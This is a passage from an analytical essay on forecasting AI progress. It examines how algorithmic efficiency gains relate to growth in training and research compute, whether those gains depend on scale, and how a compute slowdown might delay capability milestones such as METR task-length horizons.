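Splitting the question therefore helps if the parts are about as easy to judge as the whole and their errors tend to cancel, but it makes forecasts less accurate if conditional questions are harder or the same optimism affects every answer. A forecaster who overestimates AI progress in general is likely to overestimate all three quantities.

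Schindler cites a review by Fischer and colleagues that gives some support to splitting. The review found that people draw too little from new data, partly because they combine separate pieces of information badly, and a computer could do the combining for them. But the program can only combine the answers it receives, and in the crisis exercise those answers led to probabilities above 30.

Schindler quotes Dalkey's claim that a group judgment is always at least as accurate as its members' judgments are on average. This is mathematically true when probabilities are averaged and scored by squared error. It supports asking several experts, but it applies equally to direct forecasts, so it doesn't favor asking conditional questions.

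Direct judgments of AI progress are a weak baseline. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI experts, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They also report that different wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to 15 years. Conditional judgments might improve on these unstable estimates, but they might depend just as much on wording.

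Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a forecast of A given B can be scored only if B happens. In a matrix of ten events, each with a 30% chance of occurring, only about 27 of the 90 conditional forecasts could be scored. Those 27 would depend on the same ten outcomes, so they would provide much less evidence than 27 separate forecasts. If the experts meant their answers as causal claims, even these cases would not be enough to test them, because nobody observes what would have happened to A without B.

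*Conditional Trees* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used conditional probabilities to find near-term questions whose answers would most change forecasters' views of the risk from AI. This can show which questions forecasters consider informative without waiting for outcomes, but only later outcomes can show whether they would be right to change their views.

### The record of extrapolation

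Extrapolation has done better under testing, at least for the cost of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies. They went back to past years, forecast later costs from the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as changing by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

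K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it grows faster. With K at 0.10 OOM and five years of data, the typical error is 0.11 OOM after one year, 0.32 after five and 0.55, or a factor of 3.5, after ten.

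Farmer and Lafond also allowed the shock in one year to carry over into the next. The resulting formula described the spread of actual errors well across technologies and forecast lengths.

This test also uses past data, but applying one rule to 53 technologies leaves much less room for hindsight than choosing a matrix for one missile. The model includes no interactions between technologies, so any influence they had on one another became part of the trend or the random shocks. A forecaster can therefore judge the likely size of an error quite well without modelling interactions, as long as future shocks resemble past ones. That condition may fail if, for example, a government caps compute.

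The forecasting record for AI is shorter and includes some large misses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Participants could use any method, and we can't tell from a miss on capability alone whether they underestimated compute, algorithms or what a given amount of either could do.

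### Wrong trends or missing interactions

In 2023, Epoch AI raised the midpoint of its estimate for spending growth in the Direct Approach model by about 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, which makes projected spending about six times higher after three years. The earlier estimate appears to have been wrong about a single trend. It may also have missed an interaction, if investors spent more because models had improved faster than expected.

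Adding a link between compute and algorithms would not have corrected the error. The earlier formula for algorithmic progress, with s at 0.48 and k at 0.5, can show why. Suppose compute has been growing by 0.60 OOM a year, and a forecaster wrongly expects it to slow by 0.26, to 0.34. Someone who extrapolates algorithms separately keeps their growth at 0.78. Someone who includes the link lowers it to 0.65. The table compares both forecasts of effective compute with two possible outcomes, assuming that the link is real and has exactly the strength the forecaster gave it:

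| What compute does | Actual growth | Forecast without the link | Forecast with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.12 (0.26 too low) | 0.99 (0.39 too low) |
| Slows to 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.12 (0.13 too high) | 0.99 (correct) |

Correctly linking algorithmic progress to compute removes the forecast's whole error if compute slows as predicted, but increases the error by half if compute doesn't slow, because the error about compute then carries over to the forecast of algorithms. A forecaster therefore needs a good forecast of compute to benefit from modelling the interaction.

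## Whether algorithmic gains depend on the scale of compute

In the last example, the strength of the link between compute and algorithmic progress was an assumption. The actual strength depends partly on the algorithms themselves. A better method might save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, or it might save a larger proportion as runs get larger. If the proportion rises, some of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress happens only because labs train bigger models, and that part will slow when growth in compute slows.

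### Two ways to measure an algorithmic gain

The direct way to measure an algorithmic improvement is to train models with and without it. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4×. Gundlach and colleagues write this gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C FLOP. If f is 4 at every scale, the improvement is scale-independent. If f is 4 at 10^20 FLOP and 40 at 10^24, the improvement is scale-dependent, and its gain can't be given as a single number.

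Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models, because labs keep their methods secret and the training runs are too expensive to repeat. Instead, researchers often estimate how much capability should have risen from the growth of compute alone and attribute the rest, the residual, to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. Either residual includes everything the analyst left out, which for AI means better data and any errors in the compute estimates as well as better algorithms.

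### Why the two trends are hard to separate

To calculate the residual, a researcher has to know what compute contributed. The historical trend gives little help, because compute and algorithms improved together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold yearly rate in the earlier examples, shows how much depends on this. It puts 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then fits

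capability = m × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, m is the slope, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew by 4.5× a year, compute contributed m × ln(4.5), or 1.50m, and algorithms contributed the remainder. Dividing the remainder by m and taking the exponential gives the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency:

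| Slope m | Yearly rise from compute | Yearly rise from algorithms | Implied algorithmic efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9× |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7× |

All four rows fit the frontier trend equally well. Nearly doubling the slope cuts the estimate of algorithmic progress by a factor of eight.

*A Rosetta Stone* estimates its slope from families of models. Models in a family share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute, so any difference in their capability should come from compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

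The three families give 5×, 4× and 20× separately, and sampling error widens the range to between no progress and 50×. Fitting one slope to every model with a compute estimate gives 2.7×, but this slope is probably too steep, since later models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20×. Whitfill's selection problem also affects comparisons between labs, because a lab's choice of compute may depend on how good its algorithms are.

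### A shifted line or a steeper one

The formula assumes that algorithmic progress raises b but does not change m. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, this shifts the line up without changing its slope, so a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^21 FLOP also does so at 10^25 FLOP.

An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone* considers the alternative, in which better algorithms make the line steeper. If the old and new lines cross at a compute level F0, the gain over an old model trained with F is

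(F/F0)^(1 − m_old/m_new)

With a slope 25% steeper, the exponent is 0.2. The new method saves no compute at F0, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at a hundred times F0 and 16 at a million times F0. Below F0 it is worse than the old method, so labs would have no reason to adopt it while their runs were that small, and might not notice its promise. After they adopted it, each hundredfold increase in compute, about three years' growth at recent rates, would multiply measured algorithmic progress by another 2.5, even with no new inventions.

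*A Rosetta Stone* could not test whether algorithmic gains depend on the scale of compute, because the test requires frontier models trained at widely different scales, and frontier models from any one period use similar amounts of compute. The newest Llama family has the lowest slope, which is weak evidence against steepening, but Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that estimate.

A steeper line would help explain why the measured rates are so high. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a personal best guess of about 10× a year for algorithmic progress, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Either a few changes helped more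 as compute grew, or much of the progress came from data.

### Small changes that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues looked for scale dependence experimentally. They started with ablations, in which they changed one component of a working model and measured how much more compute it needed. The model was a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached:

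| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalisation | After each layer's computation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
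| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

None of the changes alone doubles efficiency, and together they yield less than their separate gains imply. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55× as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33×.

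They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant type of network for language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. This is not independent evidence, because the LSTM comparison includes the same four changes, and multiplying overstates the total by about 2.7 times in both cases.

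Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who swapped the parts one at a time would then overestimate how much each invention had contributed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

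Patel and Han found a similar shortfall between model recipes and data. Better models gave 1.24× a year and better data 1.51× when measured separately, which would multiply to 1.87×, but together they gave only 1.57×. Over six years that is about 15×, compared with 44× from multiplying the two separate totals. Patel and Han still call the gains mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But additive effects on scores imply that compute gains multiply only if a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount for every combination of model recipe and data.

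A forecaster who adds up the orders of magnitude from separately measured improvements will therefore tend to overestimate the total. This error comes from interactions among the improvements, which can occur whether or not any of them depends on scale.

### The gap that widens with compute

To test for scale dependence, Gundlach and colleagues trained each architecture at a range of sizes and fitted a line to the best results. They assumed an unavoidable loss of 1.9, and the avoidable loss came out as:

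- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089
- modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the modern version's advantage would only about double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. The LSTM's exponent is much smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. At 2017 compute levels it would be about 77×, somewhat above the 60× in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

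The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated, without running an experiment, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. By their calculation, the gain from switching is about 1.0× at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8× at 10^21, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46× at 10^25. It is unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

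Extending all the results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, produces this total:

| Change | Gain | OOMs | Share of OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in log terms. The last group includes a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This estimate comes from other studies because such models are hard to train well at small sizes.

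A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is about 2.1× a year. The 2024 study's estimate for the same period, 22,000×, is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, many small innovations, or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years.

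### How far the experiments reach

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as Chinchilla. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and, at 40 training tokens per parameter, used around 10^17 FLOP. Even the 29× figure appears to require some extrapolation, since on the fitted line an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The 3,360× figure requires extending the LSTM line by five orders of magnitude.

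Over that distance, small errors in a slope produce large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so their share seems less sensitive to such errors than the total is. But all these calculations assume that the lines stay straight. Anson Ho objects that scale dependence might itself depend on scale, so a gap that widens up to 10^17 FLOP might stop widening at larger scales.

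The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues matched the tuning of learning rates across the architectures, but acknowledge that an extensive search at every size might find settings that shrink the gap or change the exponents. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture affects exponents. Some found little change, while a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

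These results show that the assumption that capability is simply algorithms multiplied by compute fails for one very important algorithmic change among small models. That is enough reason for a forecaster not to take it for granted. Cunningham and colleagues write that the results show "conclusively" that the assumption is wrong, which is too strong for experiments at this scale.

Other evidence suggests that scale dependence may be more common than the 88% implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one with a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other with 20× at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps rising with compute, whereas the total above uses a constant 2×. Other gains may shrink with scale. One paper that Forethought cites reports that filtering training data helps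 small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute.

Much less is known about the stages after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for tasks it sometimes gets right, so the method may hardly work below a certain scale. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures how they vary with compute. Some recent progress doesn't fit the idea that gains depend on scale. Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely cause.

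### Progress relative to what

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which increases with each model. Two different growth rates are correct for this series, even though the algorithm never changes. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over them is a constant 2×.

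This can lead a forecaster to count the same improvement twice. If a Transformer is trained with 1,000 times more compute, its avoidable loss falls by 47% on the fitted line. A forecaster can get the same answer with the LSTM as the reference by adding 1.16 OOMs of algorithmic progress to the 3 OOMs of compute and using the LSTM's exponent, 0.067. But a forecaster who applies the Transformer's exponent to the 4.16 OOMs will predict a fall of 59%. The extra 1.16 OOMs exist only because the Transformer's line is steeper, and its exponent already accounts for that steeper slope.

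A forecast of effective compute should therefore use a scaling law for the same reference method as its estimate of algorithmic progress. Forecasts that combine a historical rate of progress with a modern scaling law may use two different reference methods. The resulting error is hard to find in a residual, because nobody knows how much of the residual came from a steeper scaling line.

### Whether research followed the compute

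Even if algorithmic gains did depend on scale, algorithmic progress would not necessarily slow when compute growth does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in an appendix that labs may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up.

They argue that people have little incentive to look for algorithms they can't afford to run, and no way to check that such algorithms work. In their view, this is why we don't live in a world where researchers know exactly which architecture would lead to superintelligence but can't afford the compute to use it well. By the same reasoning, labs with a growing budget have little incentive to look for methods that help only small runs. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they might redirect their research towards getting more out of a fixed budget, which economists call directed technical change. Academic labs already do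 this to some extent.

Two measurements at small scale fit this idea. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57× a year comes from published recipes that they scaled down to small budgets. The difference may arise because people who aim at a small target find savings that general-purpose recipes lack. The comparison is rough, however, because faster code can reduce training time without saving any FLOP, and Patel and Han's figure is based on benchmark scores, not loss.

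The argument works less well for the Transformer, the largest item in the total. Its estimated gain was 77× at 2017 compute levels, so it was worth adopting even for a lab that never expected to train anything larger. Its steeper scaling may have been only an added benefit. The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla change corrected a mistake whose effect grew with scale, so a lab with a small fixed budget would have gained little from looking for it. Neither case shows how many good small-scale methods remain undiscovered.

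Forethought says that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute. Using an earlier version of the LSTM and Transformer results, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency has doubled about every 7 months since 2017 with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. This suggests that progress would be slower without more compute, although nearly all the progress at 10^18 FLOP comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers. However, larger scales may open up methods that nobody could have tested before, in which case progress at a fixed 10^27 FLOP could be faster than the 10^18 estimate implies.

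### What would tell the readings apart

The first question is whether the gap keeps widening beyond the small models. An LSTM trained with 10^21 FLOP, about 1/600 of Chinchilla's compute, would be a good test. According to the fitted lines, a modern Transformer would match it with roughly 180 times less compute. If the gap stopped widening at 29×, the Transformer would need about six times as much compute as the fit implies. Patel and Han would also like to see their grid of recipes and datasets repeated at larger scales, to show whether the gains from models or from data depend more on scale.

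Those experiments would not show why past gains favoured large runs. Small-scale gains may be scarce, or labs may not be looking for them, and slow progress on small runs fits both explanations while frontier labs keep scaling up. To distinguish between them, researchers need to study developers whose incentives have changed, such as a lab that loses access to new chips but keeps its staff. They could rerun the lab's methods from before and after the change at several fixed compute budgets. If labs had not been looking for small-scale gains, efficiency at those budgets should start improving faster after the change, through methods whose advantage stays flat or shrinks in larger runs. If small-scale gains are scarce, the extra effort should produce little improvement.

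A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the lab would also have less compute for experiments. A cleaner test would use a group with a fixed training budget but plenty of compute for experiments. Labs' records of rejected methods could also help. Researchers usually try a new method on small models first, and some methods that work there fail to help larger ones. A long list of such methods would mean that labs already have small-scale gains they could return to if compute stopped growing.

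## What slower growth in compute would do to algorithmic progress

If compute grew more slowly, labs would be able to run fewer experiments, which might slow algorithmic progress even if every method saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Most of the compute that labs buy for development goes to research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models with their total spending on R&D compute. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 10%. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so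 their share of FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

### Why steady progress needs growing compute

Whitfill and colleagues describe algorithmic research with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a model of economic growth:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. θ sets the overall productivity of research. λ is the return to compute: if it is 1, twice the compute gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra experiments add little. β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

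gA = θ × E^λ / A^β

More research compute raises the growth rate. A higher A lowers it, because labs have already made the easier discoveries. For growth to stay constant, E^λ and A^β have to rise at the same rate. In OOMs a year, E^λ rises by λ × gE and A^β rises by β × gA, so

gA = (λ/β) × gE

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, gA, moves towards this rate. When gA is above it, gA falls because A^β grows faster than E^λ, and when gA is below it, gA rises. Halving the growth rate of research compute therefore halves gA in the long run. If research compute stops growing, labs keep making discoveries, but gA falls towards zero.

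In the earlier formula, ga = s + k × gc, this means that k is λ/β and s is zero, because research compute is the equation's only input to algorithmic research.

### Forecasting task length with less compute

To get from this equation to METR's time horizon for software tasks, Whitfill and colleagues make two further assumptions: the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and training compute and research compute grow in proportion. The growth of the time horizon is then

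e × (gC + gA) = e × (1 + λ/β) × gC

where gC is the growth of training compute and e is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates were constant, e must have been constant too. As long as it stays constant, the time horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute.

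Whitfill and colleagues checked whether e is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same and the training compute varies. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how the developers balanced model size and data. The gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. These results reasonably support the step from compute to capability, though they come from only two families. They do not test the research equation, which produces the predicted effect on algorithms.

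For their slowdown scenario, they took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. Compared with extending the trend in a straight line:

- AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives two years later.
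- AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if the levelling-off in the largest models is real. If the forecast assumes that e falls as compute rises, the milestone of week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

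These dates assume no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by leaving both human and AI labour out of the research equation, and they say the model would stop being accurate once such a process began. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, disputes the argument that limited compute would prevent it. The delays are therefore best read as the effect of a slowdown if compute remains the main limit on research.

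### A five-year slowdown

Suppose that training and research compute have both been growing 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 6×, close to the rates in *From AGI to ASI*. The growth of compute then falls to 2× a year for five years. Effective compute grows by

- 5 × (0.30 + 0.78) = 5.4 OOMs if the trends are independent
- 5 × (0.30 + 0.39) = 3.45 OOMs if algorithmic growth is fully proportional to compute growth

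The second forecast is about 88 times lower. Both forecasts include the direct loss from smaller training runs, so the whole difference comes from slower algorithmic progress. On a log scale, it is half of what five years of sixfold annual progress would have added. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their own model that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9× to 37×. At that slower starting rate, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 23.

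Algorithmic growth would fall in full proportion to compute growth only in the long run. When the slowdown begins, a lab has as much compute as before and the next idea is no harder to find, so progress continues at almost the old rate. It gradually slows because ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and research compute no longer grows fast enough to make up for this.

The speed of the adjustment depends on λ. The table solves the research equation for three values of λ, with β adjusted each time so that the equation still gives sixfold progress before the slowdown. It shows growth in effective compute, in OOMs:

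| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trends | 1.08 | 3.24 | 5.40 |
| Research equation, λ = 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.83 | 4.48 |
| Research equation, λ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.63 | 4.12 |
| Research equation, λ = 1 | 0.92 | 2.42 | 3.83 |
| Immediate proportionality | 0.69 | 2.07 | 3.45 |

Algorithmic growth falls halfway to its new rate in about seven months if λ is 1, but takes more than two years if λ is 0.25. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months, which fits a value near 1, and they leave it out of their forecast. They also mention that a lab needs time to turn new compute into discoveries and then into a finished model, a delay the equation omits. For the first year or two, then, extrapolating algorithms separately may be more accurate than assuming immediate proportionality. By the fifth year, separate extrapolation overestimates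 effective compute by a factor of 8 to 37 if the research equation is right.

The example also assumes that training and research compute slow down together, but a lab might keep its training runs growing quickly at the expense of research. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that labs could keep scaling training compute 5× a year for another year or two, even as growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share. Suppose a lab starts with OpenAI's 2024 split, with 10% for final training runs and 90% for everything else, counted here as research. If its total compute doubles each year while its training compute quadruples, research's share falls to 20% in three years. Research compute grows 1.8× in the first year and 1.5× in the second, then shrinks by a third in the last. A forecaster who followed only the largest training runs would see no slowdown until research had lost most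 of its share.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Algorithmic progress depends on human researchers as well as research compute. Adding researchers to the model changes the time-horizon forecast only slightly, but most of the loss in that forecast comes directly from smaller training runs. Adding them has a larger effect on algorithmic progress alone. Whitfill and colleagues give researchers an exponent of 0.67 and research compute 0.33, and assume that staff grows 1.6× a year. With those values, cutting compute growth from 4× to 2× lowers long-run algorithmic growth by only about 30%. In the five-year example, effective compute would grow by 4.2 orders of magnitude even without a lag.

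That calculation multiplies the two inputs together, which builds in an assumption about how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for scarce compute with more or better researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. Suppose a lab gets ten times as much research labour, from people or AI, with the same compute, and the two inputs start with equal weight. Its research effort grows by a factor of 4.6 if σ is 2.58, by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

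*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by greatly increasing the compute they used per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. The estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which implies that labs can replace one with the other quite easily.

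The second specification assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to frontier models. It therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. A unit of computation became cheaper over the decade, but the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

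The data are not enough to determine which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit, with 98% of the variation explained, is weak evidence for that specification. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, just on the complementary side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that labs randomly assign researchers and compute to teams. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

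In the second specification, compute tightly limits what additional researchers can achieve, but a slowdown that affected training and research compute equally would not hold back research at all. If both grow 2× a year instead of 4×, their ratio stays the same, and so does the number of frontier experiments. Research would suffer if a lab protected its training runs, as in the example above, where the ratio of research to training compute falls from 9 to 0.25 in three years.

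### Getting more from each experiment

Labs with less compute might also manage with smaller experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers needed for their published experiments. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly 1/15,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

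Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Under a cap, researchers would have reason to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop. This is an argument against assuming that algorithmic progress would slow in full proportion to compute, but the count of 36 leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed labs and much of the later testing at large scale. It also counts the Transformer the same as a minor change. Some gains depend on scale, so a method that takes little compute to discover may still need large training runs to be useful.

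The compute used to develop each improvement has also been rising, by about 2.5× a year among improvements that used a significant amount. If new methods need that much more compute each year, a lab whose research compute grows 4× a year can develop nearly 60% more of them each year than the year before, while one whose compute grows 2× can develop about 20% fewer. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it, so the trend does not show how much they needed.

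*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what is possible under hardware constraints, since its developers got close to the frontier with limited access to chips. But one company's success is only partial evidence about an industry-wide slowdown, because a company behind the frontier can learn which methods work from labs that have already run the experiments. Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. If every lab slowed down, each would have less to learn from the others.

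AI systems could help by choosing experiments better than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of compute on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task set the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it.

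The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

In the five-year example, research compute falls behind its old path by another factor of two each year. A multiplier that doubled every 12 months would exactly make up for this if AI chose all of a lab's experiments and the multiplier carried over to frontier research. The sixfold trend probably includes little of this gain, because the trend is based on models released before AI had overtaken the experts. If the multiplier kept growing at its recent rate of 16× a year, the slowdown in compute would hardly affect algorithmic progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that rate into the AI Futures Model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, the median date for superintelligence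 moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Over five years, that rate would multiply the value of research compute by about a million, so it is a poor basis for a forecast that long.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit in real research:

- **Clear scores.** Every task had a fast, reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although the sample was too small for statistical significance.
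- **Final results.** The models' final scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models were reaching the experts' level much sooner, but their lead at the end of the run was growing more slowly.
- **New ideas.** None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained an invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods.
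- **Scale.** One chip ran one experiment at a time. A frontier lab runs many at once, on far more hardware, and also has to decide which problems to study.

Other features of the test may understate what AI can do. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts, and a version of the older Opus 5.0 that spent more time thinking between experiments appeared to use compute more efficiently. On balance, TasteVal is good evidence that AI can recover some of the research lost when compute grows more slowly, at least on problems with clear scores.

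### What could slow compute now

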